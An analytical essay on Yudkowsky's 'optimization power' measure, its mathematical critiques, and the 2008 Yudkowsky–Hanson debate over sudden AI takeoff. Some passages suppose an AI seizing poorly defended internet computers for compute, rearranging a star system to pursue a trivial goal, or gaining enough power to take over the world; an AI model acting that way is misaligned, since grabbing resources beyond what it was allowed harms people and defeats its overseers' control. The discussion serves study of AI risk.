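# Is Yudkowsky's "optimization power" a useful quantity for reasoning about AI takeoff?

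## What optimization power measures and what it leaves out

Optimization power measures how well a mind, or any process that behaves somewhat like one, achieves its aims. It depends on how unlikely such a good result would have been if nothing had aimed at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. At the time, Yudkowsky was also arguing that an AI able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within weeks or even hours, a transition known as "takeoff". Hanson did not expect anything so sudden, and the two debated it at length. Yudkowsky's arguments refer to optimization throughout, which raises the question of whether the measure contributes anything to them.

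Yudkowsky sketched the takeoff argument in June 2008, before he had defined optimization power. He gave a first version of the measure on 13 September and the fuller account that later writers cite on 27 October. His main exchange with Hanson followed in November and December. Hanson and Yudkowsky's later book of the debate has 62 chapters, including a live debate from 2011.

### The definition

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10^29 atoms, and almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle of any kind, let alone one that drives as well as a Corolla. Its designers hit a very small target in a very large space. To put a number on "very small", one needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best according to whatever is doing the optimizing. The other is a baseline, a probability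 measure over outcomes that stands for what would happen with no optimizer present. (In a small finite case, where no outcome is likelier than another, one can just count.) The optimization power of an outcome *x*, in the form that Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, settled on, is then

$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=\log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{outcomes ranked at least as high as }x)}$$

where *P* is the baseline probability and the answer comes out in bits.

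If there are eight equally likely states, an optimizer that brings about the best one scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because only one state in eight is that good. The second best scores 2 bits, because two states in eight are at least that good. The fourth best scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the fraction of states that are at least as good as the result, and 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million. Scores also add across unrelated problems. A one-in-four result on one and a one-in-eight result on another make a one-in-32 result overall, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

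The number is meaningful only relative to a preference ranking and a baseline. Reversing the ranking turns the 3-bit state into a 0-bit state. The baseline matters just as much. In an example from the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, a program has to print a non-negative whole number and ranks smaller numbers higher, so it prints 0. The same output scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty.

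Yudkowsky wanted the measure partly for detecting optimizers. A high score means the outcome would be very unlikely without an optimizer, which he took as evidence that there was one. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that this reasoning has the same flaw as a p-value. Evidence depends on comparing two hypotheses, and the score describes only the one with no optimizer. If every plausible optimizer would manage at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, and although it doesn't undermine the definition, it means the score alone doesn't measure how strong the evidence for an optimizer is.

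Another difficulty is that any outcome scores highly on some ranking. Thirty coin flips produce a string that had about one chance in a billion, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would get 30 bits for it. Yudkowsky's answer is to attribute preferences to a system only when including a description of what it wants and how powerful it is makes the total description of events shorter. Hanson had raised the same worry in September, adding that it doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the things we find it useful to call optimizers mostly keep their preferences longer than we observe them.

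Yudkowsky wrote that exact optimization power, like exact Bayesian updating, can't be calculated for most real-world problems. He offered the measure as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. In his two posts, he doesn't give a figure in bits for any actual person, company or species.

### Power, wealth and intelligence

Hanson first asked what distinguishes optimization power, as defined in October, from wealth and power, "which also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals". Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain, and that his next post would address this. Another commenter suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. In September, a reader had worried that a man would become less intelligent if he lost his limbs, and Yudkowsky had replied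 that optimization power is simply the "ability to shape the world". By that definition, a rich but unintelligent person has a lot of optimization power. The raw measure does not distinguish intelligence from wealth, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did.

The next day, 28 October, he proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because neither can build what the other does. A human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which works across domains but only by running millions of live trials. Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

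The division doesn't really work, and Hanson said so at once. He suggested borrowing the economist's production function, which describes how output on a task varies with each input, and then asking which of the inputs should be called "intelligence". He admitted that this is hard too, since someone has to decide which tasks and which inputs belong together. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, asked in return how an economist would measure the inputs and outputs of a mind that doesn't use market prices. He also gave an example that counts against his own proposal, in which one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, so both have the same ratio.

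A comparison with blind guessing shows how misleading that is. A trillion random tries will typically turn up something around the one-in-a-trillion level, which is about 40 bits, and doubling the number of tries adds only one more bit. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind does no better than chance, while the second does something that chance would need about 10^24 tries to match. Yet dividing bits by operations gives them the same intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind beats another if it gets better results from the same resources.

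Expressing optimization power as a rate works no better. When readers revisited *Measuring Optimization Power* in a 2012 rerun thread, one proposed using bits per second. Another replied that this would make the score proportional to clock speed, but speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

Much of Yudkowsky's definition already existed. Among the rival definitions he listed was one by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what appears beforehand to be an immense search space. He thought this was about as close to his own notion as one could get without measuring optimization power in bits. He added the unit of measurement, which is the part of the definition that causes problems.

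### The hard cases

Commenters on the October post gave several cases in which the number does not match ordinary judgment. A reader named Toby described two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less (each millionfold increase in the number of acceptable songs takes off about 20 bits). Yet the second task is hard, while the first takes only a few lines of code.

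Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a sphere of machinery around a star to power its continuing checks that the coin is gone. The coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway, so all this scores about one bit. A third case is a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Because he knows to log in, he can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein can, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

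These cases raise different problems. In the coin case, a very common outcome satisfies the AI's goal, so its score stays low however much of the world it rearranges along the way. That should alarm anyone who wants to use bits to gauge danger. The bank account case raises Hanson's question about wealth again. Toby's case concerns the difficulty of the problem, and it was the one Yudkowsky answered directly. The constant string looks easy, he said, because a human sees the short program that produces it and hardly notices the work of inventing that program. Someone who could only submit random strings to a black box that answers yes or no would find the constant string harder to hit than the song.

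That is true of the black box. A commenter objected that this is a different problem, and that the constant string becomes easy again if the box instead returns a graded score and the searcher can learn from each answer. The target is the same size in both versions, but the searcher learns more during the search when the box returns a graded score.

Shane Legg, who had worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, had made this objection in general form in a comment on the September post. Even a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope that leads to the best point. A larger target in a smaller space may be almost impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it or there are none. Phil Goetz added the example of searching for the point closest to the origin, where adding dimensions enlarges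 the space and raises the score without making the problem harder. So a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a huge score, and Legg could not see any reasonable sense in which it would be a powerful mind.

Tim Tyler objected that if the measure ignores the number of evaluations, the time and the resources used, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option and picks the best one. In a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, he later agreed that these limits can be built into the situation, in which case a search that needs a thousand years but has only one will achieve nothing and score nothing. But he added that the limits have to be specified somewhere, or ten minutes of exhaustive search will get a different score from ten years of it. So the score applies to a program together with its hardware, power supply and deadline.

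That raises the question of where the optimizer stops. A reader in September described two identical computers buried on the Moon, running identical software, where only one has enough energy nearby to dig itself out. If the energy counts as part of the process, the two are not equally powerful, but if it counts as part of the surroundings, the same process has two different powers. Yudkowsky had said earlier in the thread that he speaks of "optimization processes" because producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not just one crew of humans. That is a fair point, but it leaves the boundary undefined.

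Yudkowsky gave Legg a more substantial reply. He argued that people confuse the difficulty of a problem, meaning the mental effort it seems to demand, with the optimization power exerted in solving it, and confuse both with the intelligence used. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Once its programmers had built it, they could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to search for its moves in every game. The fair comparison is between Kasparov and Deep Blue, and Deep Blue was the more powerful optimizer. Likewise, when people judge how impressive a solution is, they tend to discount whatever would be obvious to a human, so their baseline already includes human intelligence. Yudkowsky therefore considered impressiveness the more complicated notion, best constructed from optimization power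 and many facts about humans.

I think one has to grant, in the definition's defence, that the formula is consistent and was never a measure of difficulty. Legg was still unconvinced, and he had a point. Yudkowsky had introduced the number as a way to quantify the power of a mind, so a mind with a high number ought to be powerful. But the formula scores an outcome in one setting against one baseline. Predicting how the same mind will do on its next problem requires knowing which problems it finds hard, and the formula doesn't include that information.

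### Attempts at repair

Later writers on LessWrong mostly worked on the mathematics and didn't address difficulty. In his June 2012 critique, Armstrong accepts that an idiot king outscores a brilliant peasant, since the point is to measure how powerful a system actually is. He objects to how the measure scores gambles. The eight states from the earlier example can be given utilities from 0 to 7 (a utility is a number for how good an outcome is, where a ranking gives only the order). If a system has a 50% chance of the best state, worth 3 bits, and a 50% chance of the fourth best, worth 1 bit, the natural score for the gamble is the average, 2 bits, the same as for getting the second-best state for certain.

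If the utility of the best state rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than the second-best state, but both still score 2 bits because the ranking of states hasn't changed. If the utility of the second-best state then rises to ten trillion minus one, that state becomes far better than the gamble, and both still score 2 bits. A ranking of definite outcomes doesn't contain enough information to score risky ones, and nearly every real plan is risky.

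The obvious remedy is to bring utilities into the formula, which mattmacdermott (2023) tried in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Yudkowsky's formula uses the baseline probability of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. mattmacdermott's uses the share of baseline expected utility that comes from those outcomes, with utility measured upward from the worst outcome. He rejected the result because adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening to the list of outcomes can change the score. He wrote that this makes the score arbitrarily low, which looks like a mistake, because the score approaches Yudkowsky's original figure as the catastrophe gets worse.

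A fair coin shows this defect and a worse one. If heads is worth 1 and tails 0, all of the expected utility comes from heads, so getting heads scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as getting tails. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a billion raises the score for heads to almost exactly 1 bit. The author was right to drop the formula.

A sequel three months later, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), asked whether any formula could do the job. It sets down six formal conditions for a measure that compares what happens under some action with what would have happened by default:

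1. The score varies continuously with its inputs.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves it alone.
3. So does adding a constant to all of them. (Utilities have no natural unit and no natural zero, so a score that depended on either would be arbitrary.)
4. It is zero when expected utility is the same as by default.
5. It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
6. The score of a mixture of two actions is the weighted average of their scores.

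A measure meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility with the zero set at the default and some choice of unit. For instance, one can say "this action achieved 0.4 of the gap between outcome A and outcome B", which is valid but adds no information beyond expected utility. A seventh condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", is informal, so the post calls its theorem only "moderately strong evidence" that nothing satisfies the whole list. Because the impossibility result depends on a judgment call about that condition, it doesn't prove that optimization has no good measure.

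Yudkowsky's own formula, extended to gambles by averaging, meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 and fails the others. The post's counterexample to condition 5 has three outcomes that are equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes scores higher, at half of log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

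The conditions can't all hold, and there are two proposals for what to give up. *Optimisation Measures* presents Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which drops condition 6. His score is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have produced an expected result at least this good, so changes that don't improve the result earn no credit. The post measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This handles gambles sensibly, but the scores no longer match Yudkowsky's. As the post writes the formula, guaranteeing the best of eight states scores infinity, where Yudkowsky's measure gives 3 bits.

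The other proposal is to drop utilities. Alex Altair, who has written several drafts on the theory of optimization, argues that optimization is only ever movement up a ranking, and that utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. On this view, failing conditions about expected utility is not a fault in Yudkowsky's formula. That seems reasonable for natural selection, but it helps less with a planning AI, which chooses between gambles all the time. Rankings are also hard to combine over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that, given only the rank of each state along a path, one can pick out the best, worst or middle rank but has no justified way to add the ranks up.

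None of this supplies the baseline. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that if you know everything about a system, nothing it does is surprising, so nothing is ever an optimizer. The reply was that surprise is calculated as if no optimizer were present, whatever one actually believes. This answers the complaint as stated, but it requires specifying what the world would be like without the optimizer. Another commenter noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a sensible baseline must give it different probabilities in the two places, and argued that working out those probabilities is basically the entire problem.

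A passage that a reader posted under *Optimisation Measures* illustrates the difficulty with an old example of Yudkowsky's. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know, and you can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns. You could measure the friend's optimization power against a driver who turns at random at every junction, but that baseline doesn't match your beliefs about the drive, since you expect to reach the airport whichever way the car turns. To construct it, you have to remove the friend's purpose from your model of the world while keeping the streets, the car and the airport, which requires already knowing which part of the model is the agent.

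## The argument from optimization power to a sudden takeoff

In his June 2008 sketch of the argument, Yudkowsky objected to the usual way of forecasting technology, which is to plot a product, such as economic output or computing speed, against time and extend the line. He thought the horizontal axis should show the optimization power that went into making the product. While the same optimizer does the work, the choice of axis hardly matters, because each year adds about the same amount of power. Once the optimizer itself improves, each year adds more power than the last, and extending the old line gives the wrong answer.

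Yudkowsky argues that takeoff will be sudden because AI will improve the process that created it, which earlier products of optimization hardly did. Natural selection made brains and brains made technology, but neither product did much to improve its maker, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would. He concluded that such an AI would either get stuck almost at once or race far past human ability, and that anything in between was unlikely.

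### The optimizer so far

Yudkowsky separates the object level, the things an optimizer improves, from the meta level, the process that improves them. A cat is on the object level, and the cycle of mutation and selection that produced it is on the meta level. Cats are much more complicated than that cycle, but they don't improve it. A few adaptations do, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution searches by shuffling genes into new combinations. Yudkowsky also counts cells and DNA. These changes are so rare that biologists use them to divide the history of life. Human inventions follow the same pattern, in that people used science to find better ways to think but still have the same brains as the first farmers.

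One reader objected that brains do rewire themselves, as when blind people learn to navigate by echoes. That is true, but Yudkowsky meant the machinery that does the rewiring, which is inherited.

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky (2008) split "optimization velocity", the rate at which an optimizer makes improvements, into three factors. Slope is how many good options lie near the current design and how good they are. Resources are what the search has available, such as computing power or the number of animals in a population. Efficiency is how much useful search a given amount of resources produces.

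Suppose an adaptation lets a species get more food from the same land. Its population grows, so more mutations occur in each generation, and evolution may go faster. Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution would rise with the logarithm of the population until every nearby mutation was being tried. If so, going from a thousand animals to a million would only double the speed. He said he was "just sort of eyeballing" it, and he gave no unit for the speed and no formula for combining the three factors.

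The split explains how progress can accelerate while the optimizer stays the same, since each improvement may make several more possible. Yudkowsky pointed out that this can produce exponential growth with no change on the meta level. He argued that if progress has accelerated this way in history without feedback into the optimizer, adding that feedback should have a drastic effect.

### What brain evolution shows

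Feedback won't achieve much if each gain in intelligence is far harder to find than the one before. Yudkowsky uses the evolution of brains to argue that gains don't become harder so quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) treats natural selection on complex animals as an optimizer with roughly constant resources and efficiency. If returns had diminished sharply, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also did not need a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size. Yudkowsky concluded that returns to the search for better brains had not diminished, at least up to the human level.

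Hanson objected in a comment under *Underconstrained Abstractions* (2008) that a fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains falls far short of showing that natural selection avoids diminishing returns. He also asked whether any existing research had found this, since it would be publishable if true. Yudkowsky didn't know of any, but he replied that the two brains have mostly the same architecture, and that although selection on brain genes was stronger in the human line, it was nowhere near a thousand times stronger. He thought this evidence was good enough for his purposes.

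It does count against the most extreme kind of diminishing returns, in which every small gain takes ten times as much work as the last. Milder kinds are harder to exclude, because brain volume and elapsed time measure inputs, and there is no matching measure of output. Yudkowsky says that human brains can build toys "a thousand times as neat", but much of that is due to accumulated culture. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he allows that humans may have little more raw mental power than chimpanzees and just use it less wastefully. He also says that selection on brains may have intensified over the last few million years. If it did, the optimizer wasn't constant, and progress could have been steady despite diminishing returns.

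In *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues for a continuous acceleration rather than a sudden breakthrough by a small group. Part of his case, quoted at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for using technology, doing science or building up a culture. Those abilities later gave humans a large advantage, but they have little to do with a chimpanzee's daily problems. Humans are better at those problems too, but by a much smaller margin. So technological ability could jump when evolution began to favour it, even though fitness, which evolution had favoured all along, rose smoothly. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects it to rise smoothly.

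This is a good reply to anyone who treats the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a preview of AI. (Yudkowsky said only that the gap "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which general intelligence becomes far more powerful.) But the reply works only if developers don't overlook simple changes that would bring large gains. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought that such changes probably did exist in evolution and that the question is whether humans would miss them, which we can't learn from the fossil record. Christiano's argument also leaves part of Yudkowsky's case intact. If evolution began selecting for technological ability only recently, that ability increased greatly in a short time, which suggests that it was not very hard to find. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also notes that the continuous takeoff Christiano expects is still much faster than mainstream forecasts.

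### Feeding the output back in

Suppose someone asks an AI to design a better way of storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary engineering problem, except that the AI's own memory uses the method it is improving. It can install the new version and tackle its next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky calls this recursion and distinguishes it from humans inventing farming or science, neither of which rewrote the brain.

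He illustrates the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you have received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If you use it to buy more bonds, the new bonds pay interest too and your money grows exponentially. In general, he replaces an equation in which progress depends on time with one in which the rate of progress depends on the progress so far:

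$$y=f(t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{dy}{dt}=f(y)$$

For the bond, *y* = *mt* becomes *dy/dt* = *my*, and the straight line becomes the exponential curve *e*^(*mt*).

In the first equation *m* is ten dollars a year, but in the second it has to be an interest rate, such as 5% a year. To make the substitution, we also need to know how much more output a given amount of output will produce. For a bond, the interest rate tells us this. Yudkowsky had no equivalent for an AI, and he wrote that he didn't think solving such equations would really describe one.

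He still drew a conclusion about their general shape. Some feedback dies out quickly. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, may be able to optimize itself, but it gets only one boost in speed. EURISKO, Lenat's program for revising its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped finding more. Stronger feedback would lead to runaway growth. Yudkowsky argued that progress would be steady and slow enough for humans to follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. He called this unlikely middle case the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

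### How narrow is the keyhole?

A simple family of equations gives some idea. Let *y* be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and let

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=y^a$$

where a higher *a* means that ability feeds back more strongly into the rate of improvement. If *t* is in years, the AI starts at a pace that would double its ability in one year if the pace never changed.

| *a* | Ability after *t* years | Years to reach 1,000 times the starting ability |
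|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 61 |
| 0.9 | (1 + *t*/10)¹⁰ | 10 |
| 1 | *e*^*t* | 7 |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − *t*/10)¹⁰, infinite at *t* = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*), infinite at *t* = 1 | just under 1 |

A takeoff can be gradual for any *a* from 0 to 1, because ability then keeps growing but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Only exactly exponential growth requires *a* to be exactly 1, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that economists call a "knife-edge". When *a* is just above 1, the curve does eventually become infinite, but its early part looks much the same. At *a* = 1.1, the first thousandfold gain takes five years instead of the seven it takes at *a* = 1. Gradual takeoff therefore covers a range of values, and Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think that AI will fall outside it.

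One possible reason is that *a* is well above 1. Yudkowsky thought that brains had improved at a steady or mildly accelerating rate under constant selection, and that technology had grown exponentially or slightly faster while brains stayed the same. But by his own rule, steady progress becomes ordinary exponential growth when the output feeds back, as it does with the bond, and only accelerating progress becomes an explosion. The evidence from brains therefore supports an explosion only if the acceleration was real, which he admitted biologists dispute. The evidence from technology is stronger, although in a postscript he partly withdrew his claim that knowledge had grown exponentially. He thought goods clearly had, but he wasn't sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history.

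The other possible reason is that the relevant unit is much shorter than a year. If the table were in hours, even the slowest case would be over in under three days. Yudkowsky described his claim as a prediction that AI would miss the *human* timescale, being either too slow to notice or too fast to follow. In *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008), he points out that a 2 GHz processor can carry out about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, and that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. This is a serious reason to expect speed, but it comes from the hardware and would apply to an AI with any value of *a*.

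The argument also assumes that thinking takes up most of the time needed for each improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines how long one round of improvement takes, which it calls the generation time. A round might take seconds if the AI is rewriting the software around itself, months if it is training a successor, and decades if it needs a new way of making chips. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, ability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

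Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* more, also depends on how long each round takes. The reaction dies out if *k* is 0.9994 and grows if *k* is 1.0006. At 1.0006 it takes about 1,155 rounds to double, which a reactor can complete in a tenth of a second. With the same *k*, an AI that needed a day for each round would take more than three years to double.

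In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky about *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that AI self-improvement will start at about a human pace. AI will take over the work when it becomes about as fast at it as human researchers, because if it were much faster, it would have taken over earlier. Yudkowsky answered that things speed up suddenly at some high enough level, as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids.

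*Hard Takeoff* describes other ways for an AI to jump ahead. An AI might have fifty years of work left on the changes it already has in mind, and then gain ten thousand times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky supposed that this might make it only ten times faster, which would cut the fifty years to five. That is still a human timescale unless the extra speed feeds back strongly into further gains.

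Yudkowsky wrote that jumps, bottlenecks and sudden insights would make it impossible to predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, so he would "stick to qualitative predictions". A reader of *Hard Takeoff* asked what then justified calling the keyhole unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the small region it must pass through to hit the Earth. That distinction is sound, but astronomers can estimate the region because they know the laws of motion and roughly where the asteroid is. A similar estimate for an AI would require at least a rough idea of how likely different values of *a* and different generation times are, which Yudkowsky did not offer.

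### Researchers who run on their own chips

His most explicit model is in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Suppose chips double in speed every 18 months, and the researchers who design them are uploads, meaning human minds running as software on those same chips. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. However many doublings there are, they all fit into 36 months. (If the chips improve continuously instead of in steps, the limit is about 26 months.) The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar model in 1985, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

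Yudkowsky lets *y* stand for the total time the researchers have experienced. Chip speed grows exponentially with that time, and chip speed is also the rate at which the researchers experience time, so

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=e^y,\qquad y=-\ln(C-t)$$

which becomes infinite at time *C*. Here the step from *f*(*t*) to *f*(*y*) is legitimate, because *y* really is an amount of time. But suppose *y* stands for the researchers' speed instead. The same model then gives *dy/dt* = *y*², with the same date for the explosion. The first equation looks like far more violent feedback than the second, although they describe the same events. An exponent therefore means little until someone says what *y* measures.

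Yudkowsky wanted the scenario to show what strong feedback looks like, but he called it "not the tiniest bit realistic". He didn't think chips could become infinitely fast, and he noted that if chip design got stuck for ten years of the researchers' time, the model would get stuck too. Chips from six doublings ahead would make his uploads' progress 64 times as fast, while he guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten an 18-month doubling to perhaps 17 months. This is a useful test because one could, in principle, measure how much faster progress goes when the output increases.

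None of these steps uses a figure in bits. The axes of the June graph have no scale, the evidence from brains is in volumes and years, the bond is in dollars, and the upload model is in units of time and chip speed.

Using bits in the argument would also be difficult. On any fixed problem with a finite number of outcomes, the score has a ceiling, so it can't become infinite however capable the AI gets. Doubling the number of blind guesses adds only about one bit, so the score of an AI that guessed blindly and doubled its speed every year would rise in a straight line. Even with a correct score for every new design, you couldn't work out how much faster the next design would arrive. The argument needs that number, which is the equivalent of the bond's interest rate.

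### Hanson on growth that feeds itself

Hanson (2008), in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, compares the argument to a start-up's sales forecast. In his example, a founder tries many models of demand, and nearly all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. In the fast ones, a million-dollar investment returns billions, so the founder says the venture is worth backing even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1%. Investors are right to be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. The share of models that predict explosive growth is weak evidence of how often such growth happens.

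He added that economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth helps another. A larger population has more inventors, and better inventions can support a larger population. Cheaper transport lets industries specialize, including the industries that make transport cheaper. *Wrapping Up* (2008) says that dozens of such factors usually grow together and that the result is usually steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that speed each other up, and omits everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily reach infinity, but a real explosion needs a loop much stronger than everything that dampens it.

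Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would fail to take off, but replied that the existence of Microsoft and Google showed that no universal law rules out very fast growth. He also argued that many of the things that slow an economy, such as bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, wouldn't apply inside a single mind. Hanson answered that people take the easiest gains first, which causes diminishing returns regardless of institutions. That seems right, and these diminishing returns would affect a single mind as much as an economy.

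Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether recursion was new. Yudkowsky defined it as a new loop from the end of a chain of optimization back to the design of an optimizer near the start, as when minds, instead of evolution, make minds. Hanson thought his transport example already had such a loop. Yudkowsky's test with the chips is a better answer than his definition, because it replaces a dispute about words with a question about how strong the loop is, from a weak one that changes progress by a small fraction to a strong one that changes it tremendously. Hanson replied that he didn't know where "fractional" ended and "tremendous" began, and couldn't see how to extend the distinction from a very simple model to a realistic one.

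He tried to estimate what a strong enough loop would require. If an AI project found twenty deep insights, each doubling its effectiveness and so making the next one possible, it would become about a million times as effective. Hanson thought this would still be "nowhere near enough" for one small project to overtake the whole world, and he had found no sign of even that many undiscovered insights in the AI research he had seen.

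## Hanson's objection that the concept was untested

On the day Yudkowsky published his June 2008 sketch, Hanson replied that his own forecasts relied on long-tested social science, while Yudkowsky was using a new and untested theory. He thought the theory fitted history badly, and that people should show that a new concept works on familiar cases before using it to forecast something as remote as a takeoff. He was objecting to the concepts Yudkowsky had built around optimization, such as the split between object level and meta level, and not to the measure in bits, which Yudkowsky had not yet defined.

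### The test against history

In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (2008), Hanson turned Yudkowsky's sketch into a prediction. As he read it, innovations that change the optimizer more deeply should speed up growth more. New kinds of optimizer, such as natural selection or human brains with culture, should have the largest effect. Improvements to an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have a smaller effect, and ordinary adaptations and inventions the smallest.

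Hanson compared this ranking with a list of the most dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, threads of simple cells at 3.5 billion, cells with a nucleus at 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction at 1.1 billion and many-celled animals at 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of the five were improvements to the optimizer, and none was a new kind of optimizer. He allowed that the fossil record is too poor to expect a close match, so he said only that it didn't strongly support the ranking.

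More recent history offers better data. Growth sped up sharply with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and Hanson estimated that the three jumps were of similar size. On Yudkowsky's ranking, the arrival of humans should have caused by far the largest jump. Writing and scientific thinking didn't seem to explain the later two jumps either. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Hanson attributed farming to slowly accumulated skill with plants and animals. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support. If changes to the optimizer had mattered less in the past than Yudkowsky supposed, an AI's ability to rewrite itself might matter less too, since the AI might not know which changes to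 make.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him and that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation. When he tried to fit it in, he said that planting seeds had no direct significance for optimization, but that it eventually supported a hundred times as many people, each perhaps thinking slightly worse because of poor nutrition. Surplus crops then made governments, cities and specialists possible, and people in cities invented writing. So he agreed with Hanson that farming led to writing and not the reverse. Hanson asked why, if past speedups had no particular connection with changes to the optimizer, Yudkowsky worried that a future change to the optimizer would cause one.

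Yudkowsky answered at length in November, in *Observing Optimization*. He wrote that he hadn't thought to derive a prediction of this kind, and he thought Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy a day may displace the old kind, yet the same land will then support fewer wolves. Better weapons likewise improve a design without increasing the population. Yudkowsky wanted to track the "optimization velocity of information". For natural selection, he would look at how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change.

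He added that biologists have the same difficulty. George Williams, in a 1966 book on natural selection, had questioned the usual measures of evolutionary progress. Measured by the complexity of its life cycle, for example, a liver fluke, which passes through a series of forms in water, snails, grass and sheep, ranks far above a frog. Yudkowsky expected sex to have sped up evolution, but he couldn't say whether it should have produced more species, because interbreeding also holds a population together. His theory had many unknown quantities, such as how much search a larger population adds, and he couldn't remove them just because he wanted a simpler theory.

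The wolf example shows that a count of wolves or people is a poor guide to the quality of designs, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI would gain enough material power to take over the world. He had just said that we can't learn much about optimization from growth figures, because too many complications lie between better information and material results. The same complications apply when the optimizer is an AI. If faster optimization did not necessarily produce faster growth in the past, history gives little reason to expect that it will do so within weeks in the future.

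In *What Core Argument?* (2008), Hanson estimated that the total capacity of Yudkowsky's AI to do things, something like economic product, would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in roughly a week. He attributed roughly ten of those orders of magnitude to the size of the human population, which the AI would have to outdo. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected that some number of years of work would bring the AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more after that. He didn't say what those orders of magnitude measured.

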